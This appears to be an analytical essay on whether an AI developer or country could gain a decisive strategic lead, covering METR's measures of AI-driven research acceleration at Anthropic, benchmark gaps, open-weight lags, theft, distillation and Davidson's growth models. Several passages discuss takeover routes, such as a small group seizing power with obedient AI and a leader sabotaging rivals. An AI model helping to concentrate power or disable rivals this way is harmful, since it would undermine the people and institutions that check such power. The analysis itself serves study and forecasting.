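Developers can also improve a system without a long training run by rewriting the software around the model, which can take days. Future systems may learn new skills while they work. A company with a better product can also use the extra revenue to buy more chips, though this feedback loop is slower.

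A large speed-up doesn't require a runaway loop either. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model in which the strength of the feedback is only 0.7, below the threshold of 1 above which progress would run away. In that model, the first year after AI takes over all AI research still brings 3.5 years' worth of progress at the old pace, with no additional computing power. If that progress came evenly, a developer that automated its research four months before its rival would be about 14 months ahead, measured at the old pace, when the rival automated its own. That is a serious advantage, but far less than the decades Yudkowsky had in mind.

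### What task lengths show

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The lengths below come from Understanding AI, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Models | Task length | Doubling time | Worth of a four-month lead |
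|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 months | 1.6 times |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 3 months | 2.5 times |

Calculations from pairs of models are rough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven. The series is also hard to continue, because METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

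Faster AI progress does not prove that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up the whole field, and the leader gains little if others quickly adopt it.

### Measures of automated research

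Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

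Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't imply a similar speed-up in real training.

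Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path. A separate copy of Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human choice 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The test shows that models can often correct a mistake, but it gives little reason to think they have better judgement overall.

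Better evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain that share was.

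METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is the clearest sign so far that the self-improvement loop has begun to matter, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different methods of analysis, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR explained that lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the real improvement.

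Even so, progress has outpaced some informed forecasts. In his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Whether the loop now sustains itself

In September 2026, before METR's report appeared, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. They measured ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, and has historically taken about 2.7 times the research effort. So the feedback can sustain itself only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by about 2.7, which is roughly 15 per cent a point.

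To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model had brought no speed-up and used a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the total gain would have been more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion for that period, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

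Newer survey answers point the same way. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If productivity really doubled and the newer model scored less than five points higher, the gain per point would pass the 15 per cent threshold. But METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and even a real 12-fold gain for staff would not make the whole company 12 times as fast. If half of the work speeds up 12-fold and the rest doesn't, all of it together gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

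A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's authors calls their calibration "very loose" and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later found no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The loop was therefore probably not self-sustaining by mid-2026, but could soon become so.

How the speed-up affects the race between developers depends on who benefits from it. A model on sale to everyone is part of Kokotajlo's wind, because rivals can use it in their own research. The models behind Anthropic's latest gains are unreleased, so for now they help only Anthropic. The company also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the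 speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario predicted that leading companies would "go quiet" in this way.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a four-month lead would, if it held, equal eight months of progress at the old rate. That figure would shrink back towards four months if rivals doubled their pace by their own efforts and also narrowed the lead to two months. How far they could narrow it depends on how quickly they can copy or rediscover what the leader knows.

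## How close the developers are, and how followers catch up

If rivals stay close behind the leader, it has little time to use its advantage before they catch up. Public test scores show roughly how close they are, but the gap depends on whether one compares models, companies or countries.

### How long leaders last

Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest score on its capabilities index on each day between March 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. Seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of those leads, at 98 days.

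These figures exaggerate how often one company overtook another, because a company's new model often takes the lead from its own older one. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from o1-mini, for example, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. OpenAI also had the top score from mid-April 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

OpenAI's lead was small and uncertain, however. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and both scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores whenever it adds new results. In the slightly earlier edition of the scores that it used to study open models, Google would have led for another two weeks in early 2026.

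Companies were still competing for first place in November 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The AI testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points late in the month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new release second. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead on one benchmark in Anthropic's own results.

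### How far behind open-weight models are

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model. A newcomer could start from the level of these *open-weight* models without inventing anything. *Closed* models stay on computers the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet.

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model and scored 8 points lower. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

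The four-month figure comes from a method that favours the followers. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled data, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the runs. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag of about seven months, since Epoch found in a separate analysis that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

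The measured lag also depends on which earlier model's release date it is counted from. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 152.7. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, a former leader released in October 2025, but scored just below the next leader, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Its lag was therefore about eight months counted from GPT-5 Pro's release, or seven from Gemini 3 Pro's. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare smooth trend lines, which avoids this choice but can hide a sudden change of pace.

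Trend lines can also mislead. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and in June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a trend line that reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust the line, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how long open-weight models had taken to reach earlier top scores, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

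The gap also differs between fields. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. Open models are further behind in hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which two recent Chinese open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that require many steps. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model's lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. A developer that wanted to disable its rivals would need hacking ability far more than skill in finance, so these longer lags are more relevant.

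Old benchmarks can make followers look closer than they are, because a test no longer separates the best models from the rest once nearly every model does well on it. This is partly why *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge models from different years by a single set of benchmarks. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that developers could not train on most of it, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks.

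The most serious problem is that outsiders can't score a company's unreleased models. Suppose the best open model is six months behind the best public one, and the leader has been using a better model internally for four months without releasing it. The real gap is then ten months. Followers may hold models back too, which would cancel out part of this error. But Anthropic's latest gains come from unreleased models, so public scores don't include them.

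### The gap between the United States and China

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares American and Chinese models using votes from Arena, a website where people rate models against one another. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The report puts the gap at 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, and concludes that it "has effectively closed".

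The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero, so the gap in points is more informative. If the points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. For comparison, the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, which would mean voters preferred it 73 per cent of the time. That lead shrank to 7 points in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026.

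Voters judge answers that they can read and compare quickly, so Arena provides little evidence of whether a model can work alone for a day or find a flaw in a bank's software. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their scores by adapting their models to the site. Stanford reports that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025. The Chinese leads must have been short, since the State of AI Report said in July 2026 that no Chinese model had taken and held the top position.

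Developers look less evenly matched on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Every model that led it between 2023 and December 2025 was American, and Epoch calculated that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch treated scores within one point of each other as equal, a stricter rule than the one behind its three-month figure for open models. Nearly all leading Chinese models at the time were open-weight, so the stricter rule probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

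By late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It suggests the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if American restrictions take effect. Days later, Raschka gave a figure of 93 days for the same Kimi model.

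A reasonable estimate of the public gap is about half a year, give or take perhaps three months. If ability doubles every four months, a half-year lead makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable as the follower. Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead would be decisive, but half a year would amount to that only if technology moved 60 times as fast as it used to. On public evidence, the American leaders have a useful head start over China but are far from able to dominate it.

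### Who has the chips and the money

Chips and money are spread less evenly among developers than test scores are. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's has been tripling.

In the same quarter, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips called TPUs, with as much computing power as two million Nvidia H100s. That was twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's index, in which the United States had $285.9 billion of private AI investment and 50 of the models counted, against 30 from China. China led in research papers, with 41 per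 cent of the top ones.

Developers with less money have not yet fallen proportionally further behind in ability. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training methods have become roughly three times as efficient each year, which would have cut the computing power needed to a little under half over that period. DeepSeek may have done better than this through good engineering or by learning from other companies' models. Epoch's estimate of the computing power used for GPT-5 is also speculative, so the real saving may be smaller.

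### What companies can build

The next table lists recent models from nine companies with their scores on Epoch's index in June 2026. The last column shows how many months each model is behind the top score, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Company | Model | Released | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | under 1 |
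| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 11 |

The order below the first two places is uncertain, since Epoch's range for GLM-5.2 alone runs from 149 to 160. Google's position also depends on when the comparison was made, because its flagship was several months old by June.

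Arena's ranking is noticeably different. In March, xAI came second with 1,495 points, and the top four companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 25 points of each other. A month later, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored lower on Epoch's index than a Chinese model that anyone could download. Meta had only 1,335 points on Arena in March, behind the French company Mistral with 1,416, but then released Muse Spark and moved close to Google on Epoch's index. So a company can fall well behind and recover within about a year, at least if it is as rich as Meta.

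### What universities and governments can build

Universities used to be much closer to the leading developers. In May 2023, the best open-weight model on Arena was Vicuna-13B, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley helped build. They adapted it from a Meta model, so even then a company had paid for the most expensive part of the work. Tsinghua University shared the credit for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 in September 2025, but Epoch AI lists GLM-5, from February 2026, under Z.ai alone. Every recent model near the top of the index comes from a company, and no university could afford Anthropic's computing bill.

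Universities still train many of the people the companies hire, and they publish research that anyone can use. They also check the companies' claims. For example, Stanford researchers examined nine widely used benchmarks and found that between 2 and 42 per cent of the questions were faulty, depending on the benchmark.

Governments have built few large models themselves. The best known is probably Falcon-40B, which a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government released in May 2023. It scored 103.5 on Epoch's index, while GPT-4, released two months earlier, scored about 126. Training Falcon-40B took about a ninetieth of the computing power estimated for GPT-4. A secret state project is possible, but to match the leaders it would need a large share of the world's newest chips, which would be hard to hide. Governments influence development more by testing models, as Britain's AI Security Institute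 does, by buying them, and by deciding who may have advanced chips.

Many organisations develop AI, but few can compete to build the strongest. In late 2026 the clear contenders were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta the most plausible fourth. Perhaps half a dozen other companies, mostly Chinese, were up to a year behind. The contenders also depend on one another. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, which both build competing models.

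All four leading companies are American. If the US government can overrule each of them, they count as one pole, and China, with its own group of companies, would be the other main one.

### How followers catch up

Followers can rediscover a method once they know that it works. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with a different technique. The training process uses fixed rules to compare a group of the model's answers to the same question, so it needs neither labelled examples nor a second model to judge the answers. In February 2025, R1 was only five Arena points behind OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published both the technique and the weights, so American companies could learn from it in turn.

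Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Meta's recovery is a plausible example. The company set up a new laboratory in 2025, recruited heavily from its rivals, and released Muse Spark less than a year later. Meta also spent enormous sums on chips, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the new staff.

A third route is *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers. A follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include reasoning steps, the follower can also teach its model how to work through a problem. The follower avoids much of the trial and error that produced those answers. But a model trained only to imitate another will not normally become much better than it, so distillation is more useful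 for catching up than for overtaking.

Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, though Tom's Hardware notes that several of those companies deny it. If Chinese models are close to American ones mainly because of distillation, the gap could grow quickly once American companies block it. If they are close because of good research, the gap should last only as long as the chip shortage.

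Open weights are the easiest way for followers to catch up, because they can skip most of the training and adapt a finished model. A developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Mistral released those of Large 4. According to Cloutier and colleagues, people had done no economically valuable work with R1, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. They report that Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion word fragments a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's interface for developers handled at the end of March.

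Open weights therefore limit how far behind anyone with enough chips has to be. A new company can now start in an afternoon from a point that would take years and billions of dollars to reach without recent open models. But this limit lasts only while some developer near the front keeps publishing its weights, and the top few companies keep their flagship models closed.

### Whether theft rules out a large lead

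Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that theft alone may prevent any developer from getting far ahead. They suggest that a small lead in ability may not be enough to dominate anyone. For example, a system at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would then have to keep its rivals many levels behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point to weak computer security at AI companies. On a widely used five-level scale, a company at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. They doubt that quick fixes over a few months could raise the companies to level four or five. A capable state could therefore steal the weights and catch up at once, if it knew how to run and improve the model. A lack of that expertise may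 become less of an obstacle, because AI systems could supply some of it.

How much theft limits a lead depends on how often the thief succeeds. Suppose the leader's ability doubles every four months, a rival's own research doubles its ability every eight months, and the rival steals the leader's newest model every eight months. The two are equal just after each theft, and the leader is twice as capable just before the next one. But if both sides speed up fourfold while the thefts stay eight months apart, the leader will be 16 times as capable just before each theft. Theft therefore limits a lead strongly in a slow takeoff but much less in a fast one.

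A stolen model is also less useful to a thief with fewer chips. If the leader can run a million copies and the thief only 100,000, the thief has equally good artificial researchers but a tenth as many, so it will progress more slowly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a good case that a leader cannot count on keeping its best model from other great powers. But they wrote in 2025, and companies have had strong reasons to improve their security since then. Their argument also hardly applies to smaller developers, because few organisations are able to steal a leading model. Theft by states could keep the United States and China close together while universities and smaller companies fell further behind.

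### What slows diffusion

Secrecy makes it harder for followers to catch up in several of these ways. Ideas that would have been public stay in what Kokotajlo called the leader's hoard, and Stanford HAI reports that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. Companies also hide their models' reasoning steps, so followers can imitate only the final answers. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026.

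Restricting access to the strongest version of a model has a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its checks and to some business customers. Rivals can still try to distil the public version, but they get less from it in the fields where the safeguards apply. Chinese companies also withhold model weights. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, is not available to download, according to TecAdmin. Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the table above, was also closed. If more Chinese companies do the same, newcomers everywhere will have weaker models to build on.

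American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and some companies had got around the controls by renting computing power in other Asian countries. The US government tightened the rules on these rentals in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has since postponed releases and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which suggests that the rentals had been substantial. DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so the controls may also be creating a long-term competitor to Nvidia.

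If each year the leader's spending grows fourfold and training methods become three times as efficient, a follower can reach the leader's level of a year ago for about a twelfth of what the leader spends now, and its level of six months ago for about 29 per cent. On these rough figures, a developer that always spent a tenth as much as the leader could stay about 11 months behind, even without distillation or theft.

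Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say following is also easier because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader has to work harder for each step than its followers do. They add that recursive self-improvement could cancel the followers' advantage, in which case followers would also have to obtain the leader's newest training methods.

The same arithmetic makes it hard for a follower to take the lead. A company 11 months behind would need about ten times its present budget to catch up, and the amount needed quadruples every year. The number of developers could therefore stay large, or even grow, while fewer and fewer of them could afford to compete for first place.

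## Whether the leader could outgrow everyone else

A leader might dominate the others without attacking them if its economy grew so large that they could not refuse it anything important. The researcher Tom Davidson examined this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) because a country could follow it without breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative and deliberately leaves out how other states might respond with force.

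### Why a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. This growth is exponential, and countries' relative sizes stay the same as long as they all grow at the same rate. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both grow by 2 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use extra output to build extra workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. The growth rate itself would keep rising. He illustrates this with the equation

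*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The equation implies that an economy grows at the rate *k* × *Y*, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The table compares two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with *k* at 0.01 and time in years.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
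|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 20% | 1.82 | 1.8% | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so the equation can describe a real economy only for a while. The follower's output reaches 2, where the leader began, in the same year. The leader therefore stays 50 years ahead while the ratio of their outputs grows, much as the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars did.

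In a more realistic example from Davidson, a country's economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If it is still 14 years ahead once output doubles every two years, its economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large as its rival's. Growth therefore has to become extremely fast before an ordinary lead turns into dominance. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks.

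### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world by cutting itself off. The next table applies his equation to a leader that stops trading with all other countries, assuming they act as a single bloc.

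| Leader's share at the start | Share once the larger side has grown tenfold | Share once it has grown a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 51% | 58% | 84% |
| 70% | 93% | 99% |

A bare majority is a weak position. A leader that starts with 51 per cent has only 58 per cent after its economy has grown tenfold, which gives the others plenty of time to respond.

Davidson thinks the American share of world output could plausibly rise to about 70 per cent. He bases this, in a footnote to the Forethought essay, on Britain's share, which rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. The United States now produces one unit for every three produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would be 8 to 3, or a little over 70 per cent of the total. The same calculation for China gives two thirds.

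This is a weak precedent. Britain's rise took four centuries, most of them before the Industrial Revolution, and by the end the rest of the world still produced more than 11 times as much as Britain. A country can also multiply a 1 per cent share far more easily than a 25 per cent one.

An alliance might outgrow the rest of the world sooner than a single country could. Davidson says the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output. His rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, so the alliance would produce less than half if Japan alone stayed out.

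Dependence on foreign suppliers is another obstacle. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and some steps depend on a single firm, such as the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Davidson replies that a country with most of the world's output could withstand a temporary loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have its majority, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to negotiate better terms.

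His reply works only if the losses are roughly equal. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses half. Each side then produces 20 per cent of the original world output, so the leader no longer has a majority.

### What it would take to stop diffusion

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. These sales benefit both the seller and the buyer, but they also teach the buyer's country how the technology works, and the seller has little reason to care about that.

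He also expects much of the new technology to appear outside the leading country. If American companies had by far the best AI, they would earn the most by combining it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American system might guide German workers as they use German machines to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several American companies competed for this business, German firms might keep most of the profit.

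Governments have tried to stop this kind of spread before. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People still smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers kept leaving. By the 1840s the bans looked futile, and Parliament repealed them. Still, a delay of a few years, which meant little in the 19th century, could matter a great deal if output were doubling every few months.

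Davidson sees two plausible ways for a country to make the necessary effort. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade that helped outsiders catch up. Or the United States and its allies might try to leave authoritarian countries behind by extending their existing controls on chip exports. He considers the second more likely and adds that China could lead a similar bloc.

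A winning bloc would also set a dangerous precedent, and its members would have the same reason to distrust each other as Bostrom's conspirators do. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy band together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25.

Davidson suggests several reasons why this might not stop them. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that no smaller faction could claim for itself, or use AI to make promises they could not break. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds the ideology and government reasons the most convincing. But the government reason doesn't apply to an alliance, and for now only an alliance has the required majority.

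Overall, he thinks the leading country, either the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort.

A leader that outgrew everyone else might still be unable to control countries with nuclear weapons. In a reply to Davidson, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Davidson answered that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which might eventually make nuclear weapons useless.

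### Kokotajlo's case for a small country

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson expects too much diffusion. In the discussion below the essay, he extended his 2019 point about leaks and spying to copying products. If one country's technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because once AI systems did the research, no human employee would know the secrets.

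He concluded that even a small country with a six-month lead, perhaps Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world. This assumes that nobody attacks or blockades the country, and that takeoff is as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write.

Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. Followers would have capable AI of their own or could buy the leader's, and someone copying a product starts with more clues than its inventor had. Kokotajlo had been picturing a different situation, in which the leader had superintelligence and its rivals did not.

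Davidson estimated that on the *AI 2027* timetable, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He conceded it was quite plausible that Germany, relying on Chinese AI six months behind, would copy too slowly to catch up.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about whether followers could catch up in physical industry. Davidson expects rapid software improvement to run out eventually, after which followers would soon have AI almost as good as the leader's. If building a robot economy took many more years, followers could catch up in that too. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time its rivals close a six-month gap in AI.

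He admitted, however, that if Israel had 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would catch up quickly. The small country in his example wins only if its rivals need another six months, which he called an unlikely setup.

Existing companies might also hold out for a large share of the gains. ASML could turn down the leader's offer and deal with the second developer six months later. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy the company, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because such companies keep their secrets on isolated machines and in people's heads. He thought going around ASML would delay the leader by many months.

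Davidson said Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, for example by sabotage. Sabotage is an attack, so this argument is no longer about a country that wins by growth alone.

No measurement so far comes near the hundredfold speed-up he assumes. METR's estimate for Anthropic was only about twofold, and it covered only AI.

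### Claiming the solar system

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest could have far more energy than everyone on the planet uses now. Davidson asks whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of these resources. It might if the first to arrive can keep others out. Otherwise it might get only about 60 per cent, especially if other countries foresaw the danger and claimed their own shares.

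Even if countries divided the solar system in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose better technology has given one country 90 per cent of world output. The others will catch up once its technology reaches physical limits, but if it has claimed 90 per cent of the solar system by then, it will keep most of the wealth. The argument depends mainly on one country having already outgrown the others, and on technology that nobody has yet.

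### Whether one company could do it

Christiano doubted that a single project could outgrow the world. In an appendix, Davidson describes how a company might do so and judges the scenario plausible but unlikely.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, then use the money its better methods attract to buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable laws or sabotage its rivals. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour, but it would still need factories, machines and robots. Forethought puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output, so the company could not simply buy a majority of it.

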